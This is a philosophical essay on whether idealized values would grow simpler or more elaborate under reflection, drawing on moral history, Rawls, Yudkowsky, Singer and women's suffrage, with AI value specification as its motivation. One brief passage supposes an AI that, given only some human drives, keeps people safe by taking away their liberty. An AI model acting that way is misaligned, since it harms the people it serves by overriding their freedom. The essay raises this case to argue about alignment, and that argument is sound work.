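# Historical moral change as evidence on whether reflection simplifies or elaborates values

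## What are idealized values, and why look to history for evidence about them?

Idealized values are what a person or society would value after gaining the relevant knowledge, reasoning carefully and resolving inconsistencies. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and researchers who think about what goals to give artificial intelligence also use it. Among people who accept the idea, some expect that enough reflection would leave a few general principles, perhaps only one, while others expect a long list of separate concerns to survive and possibly grow. Nobody can observe idealized values directly, because nobody has finished reflecting. But societies have changed their minds about slavery, punishment, sex and other matters, and the record of those changes is one of the few places to look for evidence.

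Suppose a father smacks his son for misbehaving and thinks it right because it teaches the boy to behave. He then learns that it doesn't, and that smacked children behave no better a year later. Later, he visits his mother, who has dementia and sometimes throws her food, and realizes he would call the police if a nurse slapped her for it. His mother is no more open to argument than his son is. He can't find a difference that would excuse the slap in one case but not the other, so he stops smacking. Learning a fact removed his original reason for smacking, and checking his judgments for consistency led him to stop. Reflection, in the sense that matters for idealized values, means this kind of change. If he had stopped only because the neighbours had begun to stare, his conduct would have changed without reflection.

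### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of such reasoning in 1971 and called it reflective equilibrium. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person begins with considered judgments, which she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and stands to gain nothing from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for those judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. The father gave up a judgment about smacking, but he could in theory have kept it and concluded that the nurse may slap his mother. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree. In the narrow version, she only makes her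 initial opinions consistent. Rawls favoured a wide version, in which she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology, economics or biology, and may give up any of her initial convictions.

Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide reflective equilibrium. He also allowed that even one person may have no unique end point, because where she stops may depend on her initial judgments and the order in which she reflects. Speaking of "the" idealized values of a person therefore assumes that her reflection has a single end point. The method also doesn't determine how many principles she should end up with. On one variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person reaches equilibrium once her judgments at every level of generality fit together. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most well-being,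 could meet that condition with a single general judgment, and someone who distrusts moral theory could meet it with thousands of specific ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a related idea to the question of what a very powerful AI should be built to do. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision but fail to help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everybody and to much harder questions. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they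 conflict or become unpredictable. Yudkowsky offered the scheme as a starting procedure that humanity could rewrite or abolish through its extrapolated wishes, and he said in the same essay that he might scrap it within a year.

The scheme is neutral about whether values simplify. Yudkowsky wrote that if some moral argument would persuade anyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would reach the same conclusion. He did not think this would happen.

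### The claim that human value is complex

Yudkowsky's doubts came from psychology. A person's values can be written as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ..., with one term for each thing that moves her. He thought human beings have hundreds of such drives. If programmers accurately copied ten of them into an AI, it would still ignore U₁₁ through U₂₄₅ (an illustrative number), and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of what to care about, and had little patience with colleagues who proposed to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles".

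The later and more careful statement of this view is *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Complexity of value* claims that an AI would need a large amount of information about what is right to do the right things without consulting people any further, and that no short rule could replace that information. The entry begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many others.

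One can try to shorten such a list by arguing that people want one item only for the sake of another, such as freedom for the sake of happiness. Arbital's test for such arguments is to imagine an agent that cares only about happiness and has the power to do as it likes. The agent would ignore freedom and manufacture an enormous number of brains, each set to maximum happiness. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they wanted freedom for more than the happiness it brings. The entry also contrasts value with factual inquiry. A couple of rules for factual inquiry (prefer simpler hypotheses, prefer those that match the evidence) carry over from finding fruit to predicting the motion of planets, but on this view value has no such core.

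All this is evidence about the values people have now, and even if it is entirely correct, idealized values could still be simple. The Arbital entry acknowledges that nobody can definitely establish the complexity claim without first settling on an account of what makes something valuable, such as reflective equilibrium. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve, on the ground that Steve hurts people. In truth Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This removes one term from the sum, although it was a real and strong motive. Other terms might drop out because they turn out to be means to something else. Someone could begin with 245 terms, correctly counted by a psychologist, and end with three.

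Defenders of complexity argue from counting, but their argument treats the results of reflection as a random draw, which they are not. For every string of 990 bytes there are about 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes, so hardly any long string has a shorter equivalent, and by analogy we should not expect a long specification of human values to have one. This would be close to decisive if the results were random. But the father in the example looked for an exception he could not justify and removed it, and anyone who reasons as he did will tend to shorten the list. We cannot learn from the counting argument how strong that tendency is or what works against it.

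A mother who loves her children does not want to become indifferent to them, and she would think any reflection that made her so had gone wrong. Attachments like hers therefore tend to survive reflection, but so do prejudices, which means that a concern's persistence is weak evidence that it deserves to persist. People who start with a strong taste for simple principles would probably also end with simpler values than their neighbours, and nothing in the process of reflection forces the two groups to agree.

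### Two hypotheses

The disagreement is between two hypotheses. On the simplification hypothesis, people who reflected fully would find that most of their present concerns are either arbitrary or derived, meaning that they value them because, given the facts, they serve something else. They would be left with a few basic concerns, valued for their own sake. On the elaboration hypothesis, most of their separate concerns would survive as basic ones, and they would acquire others as they learned more. The father's case fits either hypothesis. He removed an exception from a rule against hitting people, which is a simplification. If he also began to care in the process whether his son trusts him, which he had never thought about before, he gained a new concern as well.

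Two older philosophical terms, monism and pluralism, are close to these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monism as the view that there is one ultimate value, and pluralism as the view that there are several, which do not reduce to one another or to anything more basic. A hedonistic utilitarian is a monist, who values friendship and knowledge only for the pleasure they bring. W. D. Ross was a pluralist, who thought that there are several basic duties with nothing in common. Hardly anyone denies that there are many good things at the level of ordinary choice, so the dispute is about how many values are ultimate. A theory can also be monist in name only. If "well-being" is shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, then a theory on which only well-being matters has three values.

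The two pairs correspond only roughly. Monism and pluralism are claims about how many basic values there are, while the hypotheses are about which direction reflection would move people. A society that went from two hundred basic concerns to four would have simplified its values but would still be pluralist.

Pluralists emphasize regret. Someone who rightly gives up a friendship to look after a parent may reasonably go on regretting the loss of the friendship. If both options had offered only different amounts of the same thing, it is hard to see why anyone would regret taking the larger amount. This is a fair description of moral experience, but again only as it is now, and a determined monist can reply that reflection would remove the regret too.

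The utilitarian Peter Singer has supplied a model for that sort of removal. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Singer, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that pushing resembles the violence humans faced as they evolved, while throwing a switch does not. He thinks it does not matter morally how long a way of killing has been possible. If he is right, a careful thinker would drop the distinction, and one who found many such explanations might end up caring about very little besides how many people die.

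*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an example on the other side. A hunter-gatherer cares about succeeding in the hunt and becoming chief. A modern computer scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, could end with every cell switched off. The hunter-gatherer cannot state this question, let alone care about the answer. If learning makes such concerns possible, it may multiply them without limit. But the computer scientist's concern may not be a new basic one, only curiosity applied to a new object. The same doubt applies to most of the historical cases.

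### Why consult history

We cannot run the ideal test of the hypotheses, which would be to watch people complete their reflection and see what they then value. Shorter experiments are not encouraging. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, the order and wording of moral problems swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. But societies have argued about morals for centuries as new facts came in, and they have left records of what they believed before and after. Yudkowsky used that record to argue that an AI should extrapolate values rather than adopt present ones, because slavery and segregated buses had once seemed normal and some present practice may look as bad to later generations. A reader's comment in the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* adds that evolution had no need to make human values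 consistent, so people discover the conflicts only as they reflect and as circumstances change. On this view, one can then ask which values have been winning and which losing.

Moral change is a neutral term for any shift in what a society treats as right, wrong or worth protecting. Moral progress is moral change that is an improvement by some stated standard. In *Moral progress*, a survey of recent philosophical work, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) distinguish a broad conception of progress, which includes any morally desirable change, from narrower ones. One narrow conception includes an improvement only if people brought it about through their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning. The fall in European murder rates since about 1450 is progress in the broad sense but probably not in this narrow one, since it seems to result more from stronger states than from any change in moral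 belief.

Studying only moral progress, rather than all moral change, can bias the evidence on whether reflection simplifies or elaborates values, because the result depends on how progress is defined. Singer measures progress by a single criterion, the widening of the circle of beings whose interests count. Martha Nussbaum uses a list of ten capabilities that every person should have, among them bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Sauer and colleagues favor a plural approach. Someone who counts only Singer's kind of improvement will find a single principle spreading through history, because they have left out everything else. Counting all moral change, good or bad, avoids this bias.

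The philosopher Michael Huemer argues, according to Sauer and colleagues, that the recent and consistent movement of many societies toward liberal values is best explained by people shedding biases and coming closer to objective moral truths. His critics answer that liberal norms spread because they keep people safe and help societies cooperate and grow rich. The same objection would threaten any inference from history to idealized values, so it matters how much of the change came from reflection.

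The answer matters to people who want to specify values for AI. If idealized values are few and simple, it might be possible to find them and write them down. If they are many, designers will need a less direct method, such as a system that learns values from people or extrapolates them as Yudkowsky proposed. Even a small omission may make a specification worthless. Arbital gives the example of one that covers everything in a good life except that somebody must be conscious to live it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* sets out a view with similar stakes, on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that the best ones could. Its companion piece, *Convergence and Compromise*, asks whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to pursue it. If they would, even a global dictatorship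 might have a good chance of turning out well. Simple values would not guarantee this agreement, since one person might reduce everything to pleasure and another to obedience to God.

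## What would it mean for values to become simpler or more elaborate?

Suppose a hospital treats only people from its own town, and its doctors care only about curing them. Its values could change in five ways. It could admit strangers, so that more people count. The doctors could add a basic concern besides cures, such as whether patients agree to their treatment. They could add or remove exceptions, for example by being honest with every patient except the dying. They could change how they weigh one concern against another. Or they could write more rules to serve the concerns they already have. Doctors who learn about germs, for example, need many new rules on washing and sterilizing, but they still care only about curing their patients.

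Values can grow in one respect while shrinking in another. When a country that let only men vote extends the vote to women, the rule covers more people but gets shorter, because it no longer needs the word "male". The dispute between the simplification and elaboration hypotheses is mostly about basic concerns and the exceptions to them, so the number of rules in force has little bearing on it.

### Description length

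A single measure, description length, covers all five changes. The description length of a society's values is the length of the shortest instructions that would let a stranger work out what the society approves of in every case. The stranger knows every relevant fact and reasons perfectly, but has no idea what people in the society care about. The idea comes from information theory, where in the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million sevens is simple because a one-line program can print it, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the string itself.

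The stranger already knows about germs, so "cure the patients" is enough to produce the rules on washing. Derived norms therefore add nothing to description length, and the length of a legal code is a misleading measure of the values behind it. Traffic law runs to hundreds of pages, but most of it follows from people wanting to arrive quickly and safely, and it grew because there were more cars. Some rules, such as which side to drive on, don't follow from any concern, but nobody values driving on the left for its own sake.

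Description length also depends on the language of the instructions. If a language has a single word for free adult men born in the city, a law that lets only them vote is very short, and a law that includes everybody else may take longer to write. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That amount matters little for very long descriptions, but it could easily exceed the length of a moral code. The best precaution is to describe the older and newer values in the same vocabulary, and to count the definition of any word that only one of them needs toward the length of its description.

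A short phrase may not fully describe someone's values. If someone cares only about obeying God, her values take few words to describe, because she sees what God commands as a fact, which the stranger would know. But most believers would doubt that a command to torture children came from God, which suggests that they also care about children and that "obey God" leaves something out. "Do whatever is good" is also short, but it would give the stranger no guidance.

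### A worked example

In a society with 20 groups, a norm against killing needs 20 yes-or-no entries if it lists separately whether each group is protected. A norm that protects everyone needs only one entry, as does a norm that protects nobody, so simple values may still be terrible.

A norm can become more complex before it becomes simpler as it expands from protecting one group to protecting everyone. "Protect only our own group" is brief, since picking out one group in 20 takes four or five yes-or-no answers. Suppose the society then extends protection to nine other groups, for a mixture of reasons such as treaties, trade and marriage. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten groups, so identifying the protected set takes 17 or 18 answers. Once the society protects all 20 groups, no answers are needed.

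Asking only whether a being counts morally often leaves out how much it counts. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, separates the width of the moral circle, meaning which beings count at all, from its depth, meaning how much weight their interests get. On Peter Singer's view, comparable interests count equally, so a single weight serves for everybody, a shape Ruiz calls a cylinder. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchical view, which Ruiz thinks most people share, on which weight falls off from family to strangers to animals, as in a cone. The two shapes can include the same beings, but the cone needs either a separate weight for each group or a formula that sets weight by distance. Many historical changes affected only the depth. Ruiz points out that women, for example, rarely had no standing at all. People have sometimes given enemies in war negative weight, thinking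 it good to destroy them.

Concerns add complexity in a different way, because people have to weigh them against each other. If a society can express all its concerns in a common unit, then k concerns need k − 1 exchange rates, because one concern serves as the unit and each of the others is converted into it. But perhaps the way people weigh life against honesty, and honesty against loyalty, does not settle how they weigh life against loyalty. They would then need a separate ranking for each pair, or k(k − 1)/2 rankings. Going from three concerns to six raises that count from 3 to 15, while the number of exchange rates with a common unit rises only from 2 to 5.

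The table combines the two parts of the example. A society with three concerns makes its norm universal and acquires some new concerns over the same period. Each total is the sum of the entries for who counts, the concerns, and the rates or rankings between them.

| | Entries for who counts | Concerns | Total with a common unit | Total with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 3 | 25 | 26 |
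| After, with three new concerns | 1 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| After, with four new concerns | 1 | 7 | 14 | 29 |

With separate rankings, the society can add three new concerns and still have simpler values than before, but a fourth makes its values more elaborate. These totals are crude because they treat every entry as equally long. A yes or no takes a single bit, whereas a full account of friendship might fill a book. In a realistic case, the concerns would probably take up most of the length.

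The figure of 15 also assumes that the rankings don't all follow from a single ordered list. If life comes before honesty and honesty before loyalty, a consistent person also puts life before loyalty, so one ordered list of six concerns gives all 15 rankings. Separate rankings are needed only where the order is circular or changes with the situation. Reflection should remove many of the circular rankings, but it may well leave those that depend on the situation, since someone can think hard and still believe that honesty outweighs kindness in a courtroom but not at a deathbed.

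A society may also stop noticing its trade-offs without having simplified its values. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's point that growth relieves people of ugly choices, so richer societies can respect more individual rights. Doctors in a rich hospital may never have to choose which of two patients gets a bed, but they still have a view about who should get it, and that view will matter again in an epidemic.

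### Ten types of moral progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress. They began with changes that most people regard as improvements, such as the abolition of slavery and of the cruellest punishments, and sorted them before committing to a theory. The table gives an example of each type from their book. The last column, which is not from the book, shows each type's usual effect on description length.

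| Type of progress | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid norms | People refrain from killing because they think it wrong, and not only from fear of punishment | Neither |
| Better moral concepts | Blame comes to depend on what a wrongdoer knew and intended, and not merely on what he caused | Elaborating |
| Better understandings of the virtues | Honour comes to mean integrity and dignity, where it had meant chastity for women and readiness to fight for men | Elaborating |
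| Better moral motivation | Moral motives do more to determine how people behave | Neither |
| Better moral reasoning | People remove arbitrary limits on who has basic rights | Simplifying |
| Proper demoralization | People stop thinking it wrong to lend money at interest | Simplifying |
| Proper moralization | People come to think duelling wrong | Elaborating |
| Better understandings of moral standing and status | More people recognize Africans as moral equals during the campaign against slavery | Simplifying |
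| Better understandings of the nature of morality | People stop seeing morality as a bargain among those who can harm or benefit one another | Neither |
| Better understandings of justice | People accept that they can owe justice to future generations | Simplifying |

Several of these verdicts depend on the example chosen. Better moral reasoning simplifies values when people remove an arbitrary limit, but Buchanan and Powell also credit it with new distinctions, such as the one between preemptive war, against an enemy about to attack, and preventive war, against one who might attack someday. Recognizing Africans as equals removed a distinction of status, while giving great apes and whales a higher status than other animals adds one. The newer idea of honour is simpler in that it no longer needs a version for each sex, but it has more parts, and Buchanan and Powell call it more complex.

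Moralization and demoralization are harder still to classify, because people can gain or lose a norm without changing their basic concerns. Parisians in the sixteenth century burned cats as public entertainment. If the people who first condemned this already objected to pointless cruelty, they gained a new norm but not a new basic concern. Likewise, someone who condemned charging interest only because she thought it ruined the poor will drop that norm when she learns that it need not ruin them, but her concern for the poor stays the same.

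Four of the types simplify values, three elaborate them and three do neither. This tally is not evidence for either hypothesis, because one type may have a thousand instances in history and another only two, and because the list leaves out every change for the worse. Buchanan and Powell also regard the list as provisional. They suspect, for instance, that better concepts count as moral progress only when they lead to better compliance, motives or virtues. Recognizing ten types of progress also doesn't require holding many values, since a hedonistic utilitarian could accept the whole list as ten ways of producing more pleasure.

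The types of moral change also overlap. Sauer suggests that growing concern for foreigners could equally be an expansion of the moral circle or the demoralization of tribal boundaries, in which people stop attaching moral significance to tribal membership. Description length is the same under either label, which is a good reason to use this measure despite its faults.

Ruiz also describes cases in which a society puts less weight on honour, purity and tradition and more on harm and freedom. Such a shift usually neither simplifies nor elaborates values, because the number of concerns stays the same unless one loses all its weight. Courts once tried animals for crimes, and Sauer mentions the execution of pigs. People who gave up the practice had to distinguish beings we can wrong from beings we can blame, so they needed two categories instead of one. Sauer also reports a view common among sociologists,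 that modern societies have separated the standards of law, science, art and religion, whereas earlier ones treated the true, the just, the beautiful and the holy as much the same thing. This separation gives people more standards to keep track of, though morality itself may cover less.

### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes replacement, development and refinement as ways one person's values can change. Anna replaces a value with a new one on the same issue when she, a former meat eater, comes to believe that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. Bob develops his values when he keeps his commitment to courage and also becomes committed to compassion. Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, refines this value when she decides that it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

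Bob's values have become more elaborate, since a full description would now need to include compassion and some way of weighing it against courage. Clara's case looks like a smaller elaboration, although "do not deceive people" is no longer than the rule she started with and covers nearly everything that rule was for. Anna may have simplified her values. If she already objected to needless suffering but had left animals out, she replaced her view about diet by removing an exception about who counts.

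Ammann's scheme has no term for losing a value without replacing it. A historian who used only its three terms would have trouble recording that a society stopped caring about ritual purity, and would tend to find elaboration everywhere. Evidence about the two hypotheses therefore also has to include cases where a value was lost and not replaced.

### New concepts or a deeper grasp of old ones?

Bob's compassion counts as an addition only if it was not already part of what he valued. There is a similar dispute about whether moral progress adds new concepts or draws on existing ones. Moody-Adams (1999) argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that progress in moral belief consists in deepening our grasp of concepts we already have. She argues that totally new moral concepts could not produce such progress, because people could not assimilate them or spread them widely. She concludes that past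 societies went wrong because they refused to examine their practices critically, even though they had the ideas they needed.

Moody-Adams's central case, as Buchanan and Powell describe it, is a society that has applied equality only among men and comes to see that it also holds between men and women. They accept that some progress works like this. But the change in the idea of honour did more than extend an old concept to new cases, and they regard sexual harassment and natural rights as entirely new concepts. They add that Moody-Adams cannot rule out new concepts without a criterion for where a deeper understanding of an old concept ends and a new concept begins, and that she gives none.

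Anyone who calls the concept of sexual harassment new needs the same criterion for telling concepts apart. If we identify a concept by the broad kind of thing it is about, sexual harassment is a form of injustice, and people had the concept of injustice long before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment", so the change added no new concept. Some psychologists instead treat a concept as a small theory of its category, made up of beliefs about what the members have in common, what causes them and who is usually responsible. Nobody could deduce such a theory of sexual harassment from the general idea of injustice, so on this account the change did add a concept.

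We can leave this undecided when judging complexity. The stranger's instructions grow by about the same amount whether the extra material goes under "injustice" or gets its own heading. If the stranger could work out that the conduct is wrong from the old account of injustice and the facts about offices and bosses, the instructions do not grow at all, however many concepts we count.

The philosopher Matthew Congdon goes further than Buchanan and Powell. In his book *Moral Articulation*, the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he describes Moody-Adams as a partial historicist, who holds that beliefs and practices change but fundamental concepts do not. Congdon denies that any concepts are fixed in this way. He thinks that people who coin a concept such as genocide or sexual harassment make sense of experiences they already had, and may also make new ways of living well possible.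 Linh Mac, who comments on the book, notes that a new concept also changes related ones, as the concept of sexual harassment changed how people think about coercion. If that is right, we can't calculate the length of a new description of our values by adding the new concept's length to the old total, because the descriptions of some existing concepts change too.

Another commentator, Mark Hopwood, objects that Congdon still keeps a fixed principle, that human beings should live good human lives. Congdon replies that the core of this principle is a formal placeholder, which people can fill in many different ways. On that reading, the principle is short only because, like "do whatever is good", it leaves open what is good, so it doesn't support the simplification hypothesis.

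### The derivability test

It is more useful to ask of any historical change whether someone who had only the older concerns, but knew the new facts, could have derived the new norm. If she could not, people probably acquired a new basic concern. Otherwise, the change gives us no reason to think they did. Arbital's thought experiment about an agent that cares only about happiness is a version of this test for present values.

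Some cases are easy, like that of Yudkowsky's Fred, who wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond. A person in 1900 who objected to poisoning children would have objected to smoking around them after learning what tobacco smoke does to their lungs.

Medicine is a harder case. Buchanan and Powell describe how doctors moved from a crude paternalism, which aimed only to prevent harm and do good, to a view that also requires respect for a patient's autonomy. If a doctor with only the older concerns learned that patients often know better than he does what will make their lives go well, and that people who expect a doctor to override them stay away until it is too late, he would conclude that he should nearly always consult his patients. But he would not conclude that he must accept a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion when he is certain that it would save her, that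 she would later be glad of it, and that nobody else would ever hear of the case. Modern medical ethics requires him to accept her refusal even then. So part of the modern norm follows from the older concerns and the new facts, and the part that doesn't is evidence of a concern that the older doctor lacked.

The result depends on how broadly one states the older concerns, since almost anything follows from "do what is just" and hardly anything from "do not strike a fellow townsman". A fair statement uses terms that people of the time would have accepted and were already using to settle other questions. The new facts must also be factual claims, such as "slaves feel pain as their owners do", and not the norm that the test is supposed to derive, such as "slaves deserve the same consideration as their owners".

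If someone excludes a group from moral concern because she thinks its members feel less pain, she will include them when she learns otherwise. But if she excludes them because they are not her people, she has made no factual mistake, and new facts alone will not change her mind. She would also have to come to see the exception as arbitrary. If she does, universalization has simplified her values without adding a concern, but the new norm did not follow from her old values and the facts.

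Sometimes a person's older concerns seem compatible with more than one outcome. Ammann counts a change as a genuine change of values only if it could have gone differently. For example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that a state with a monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. But the facts might settle which view fits her concern. If she cares only about how much violence there is, she can find out which policy leads to less of it. If she becomes a pacifist while granting that such a state would reduce violence, she has come to care about something else too, perhaps not taking part in violence herself.

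Ammann also argues that value change must be common because people keep meeting situations they have never imagined and so cannot already have values about. This does not seem to follow, since an objection to poisoning people already covers poisons that no chemist has yet invented. New situations guarantee that people will need new norms, but those norms may express basic concerns that people already had.

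A norm that passes the test may still have become a basic concern. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and then often come to want it for itself. People could also come to value privacy or free speech for its own sake. The test is also vulnerable to hindsight, because anyone who knows which norm won can usually construct an argument for it from older premises. A derivation published while the norm was still unpopular is much better evidence than one a philosopher supplies two centuries later.

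## Did moral change mainly extend old principles to more beings?

According to the best-known account of moral history, people have kept much the same principles and applied them to more and more beings. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky gave this account its classic form in his *History of European Morals* (1869). He wrote that people's benevolence at first takes in only their family, then by stages their class, their nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. In his view, each age sets its own standard, but the standards all move in the same direction. If Lecky was right, a good deal of moral change has consisted of removing exceptions, as the simplification hypothesis predicts.

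Lecky thought moral history involved more than a widening circle of concern. In his preface, which the Online Library of Liberty prints as *Lecky on writing a history of morals*, he separates the moral standard, or how far people demand and practise the virtues they recognize, from the moral type, or the relative importance they give to different virtues. A widening circle raises the standard of one virtue, humanity, but the type can change at the same time. Lecky believed modern civilization favoured the gentle and industrious virtues more than reverence or self-sacrifice.

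Charles Darwin gave a similar account two years later in *The Descent of Man*. As tribes join into nations, he wrote, each person can see by the simplest reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, "only an artificial barrier" keeps him from extending them to all nations and races. Sympathy for animals comes last, and it spreads from a few people by teaching and example until it becomes part of public opinion.

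The historian of science Radick (2024), in *As Man Advances in Civilisation…*, traces how this passage was used in the twentieth century and after. UNESCO quoted a shortened version in its 1950 statement on race, and the psychologist Steven Pinker used the same version as an epigraph in 2011. The shortened version makes Darwin look like an early defender of equal human rights. But Darwin believed in a scale of races with Europeans at the top, and he expected the "civilised" races to exterminate the "savage" ones within a few centuries. In Radick's account, whenever Darwin reached out to other races, he was also reaching down to them. The same words described inclusion at a lower rank in 1871 and inclusion as equals in 1950, so we cannot tell how much an author thought a group should count just from a text that extends moral concern to it.

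### Singer's mechanism

Lecky and Darwin mainly described a trend. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer borrowed the image from Lecky and tried to explain the trend.

His explanation begins with a quarrel over nuts in an early human tribe. A woman claims that she may take nuts other people have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without giving a reason, but people can talk, and the others will ask the woman why she should be treated differently. "It benefits me" will not satisfy them, since any of them could say the same. She needs a reason that the whole group could accept, for instance that she is a great warrior and that warriors deserve more. She may have picked this reason because it suits her, but it commits her to accepting that anyone who fights as well must get as many nuts, and that she must get fewer if her skill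 declines.

This impartiality extends only to the tribe, whose members could still agree to rob their neighbours. The next step comes when people begin to see their own society as one among others. Herodotus tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead. Both groups were horrified. Someone who hears the story may wonder what is so special about her own customs, and then about her own people. Singer argues that she can't consistently reject "it benefits my village" as a justification while accepting "it benefits my country".

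Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on it cannot tell where they will end up. Our ancestors learned to count for everyday purposes, and their descendants arrived at irrational numbers without looking for them. His moral examples are more modest. Authorities in much of Europe once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the change to people from countries that gave the French the same rights, but France dropped that condition in 1819. In the United States, the economist Gunnar Myrdal found in the 1940s that people arguing about race kept appealing to principles about all human beings, since those were the only ones that every group accepted. Singer admits that an appeal to all humanity would have seemed absurd in Plato's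 time, and Plato asked only that Greeks not enslave other Greeks.

Singer would extend moral concern to all beings that can feel pleasure or pain, including most animals, but no further. The latest candidates are AI systems, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that we should give some consideration to any being with a realistic chance of mattering morally.

Consistency alone does not require someone who favours her own country to give everyone equal weight. A patriot could consistently hold that all people should put their own country first, since she would no longer be calling her conduct right and foreigners' conduct wrong merely because hers benefits her side. Singer allows something like this for families. He notes that ethical systems everywhere recognize special duties to kin, within a framework where my duties to my kin matter no more than yours to yours.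 Consistency does rule out the conqueror who takes his neighbours' land and is outraged when they take it back. Ruling him out is already a large change from most of the ancient world, but it falls well short of giving everyone equal weight.

### Consistency reasoning

Singer's mechanism works only if people notice when they are treating like cases differently. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people do this in ordinary life, through what they call moral consistency reasoning. Someone judges two cases differently, and a critic (or her own conscience) suggests that they are alike. She must then either find a morally relevant difference or change one of her judgments. The father who stopped smacking his son after he imagined a nurse slapping his mother reasoned in this way. He compared two cases and needed no general principle, whereas in Rawls's method people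 also test their judgments against principles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* discusses evidence that people judge both by a fast, emotional process and by a slower, more deliberate one. One of the more optimistic responses it presents is that the habit of comparing cases may be a good way to settle clashes between the two. This does not always work. In an experiment Singer describes in a 2011 afterword, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Most called it wrong, and many still did after conceding that none of their reasons applied. Singer contrasts this with attitudes to race. Babies prefer faces of the most familiar race from about three months, yet many adults condemn racial discrimination and support laws against it.

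*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2020), which develops Campbell and Kumar's model, criticizes most philosophers who reason from cases for saying little about how they resolve inconsistencies.

The gap that *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* identifies matters for the two hypotheses because there are two ways to remove an inconsistency. Someone who finds one can drop an exception, which makes her values simpler, or find a distinction that justifies the exception, which may make them more elaborate.

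In the trolley cases, keeping common moral judgments can require increasingly subtle distinctions. Perhaps pushing the man off the footbridge is worse than switching the trolley because it uses him as a means. But Singer describes a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man asleep on the loop. Switching the trolley now uses that man as a means, yet most people still approve. Anyone who wants to keep all three judgments needs a subtler distinction. Singer instead gives up the judgment about the footbridge. Both responses can be consistent, but only Singer's simplifies a person's values.

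### Votes for women

Campaigners for women's suffrage could appeal to a principle that their opponents already accepted. In the Declaration of Independence, the American colonists had justified their revolt by saying that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, adopted a declaration modelled on it that changed "all men are created equal" to "all men and women are created equal". In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to replace "man" with "person" in a bill that extended the vote, but he lost by 196 votes to 73.

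Some defenders of the exception for women gave reasons for it. Mill's father, James Mill, had argued in 1820 that people need the vote to protect their interests, but that nearly all women could do without it because their fathers or husbands shared theirs. On this view women's interests counted, and the exception rested on a claim about how men behave. That claim was weak, since English law at the time gave a husband his wife's earnings. William Thompson, drawing on the ideas of Anna Wheeler, published a book-length reply in 1825, 93 years before Parliament gave the vote to any women. So women's suffrage passes the derivability test, and it was derived at a time when hardly anyone wanted it.

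Other parts of the change are harder to derive. Many people thought of the voter as the head of a household, who spoke for everyone in it. Removing the word "male" from that idea gives the vote to widows and single women with property but not to wives, and some British suffrage bills of the 1870s expressly left wives out. To give wives the vote, people also had to accept that a government answers to individuals and not to households. This was a new view of marriage and representation, though James Mill's own premise supports it. The voting rule also became longer before it became shorter, since from 1918 to 1928 British women had to be 30 to vote, while most men could vote at 21.

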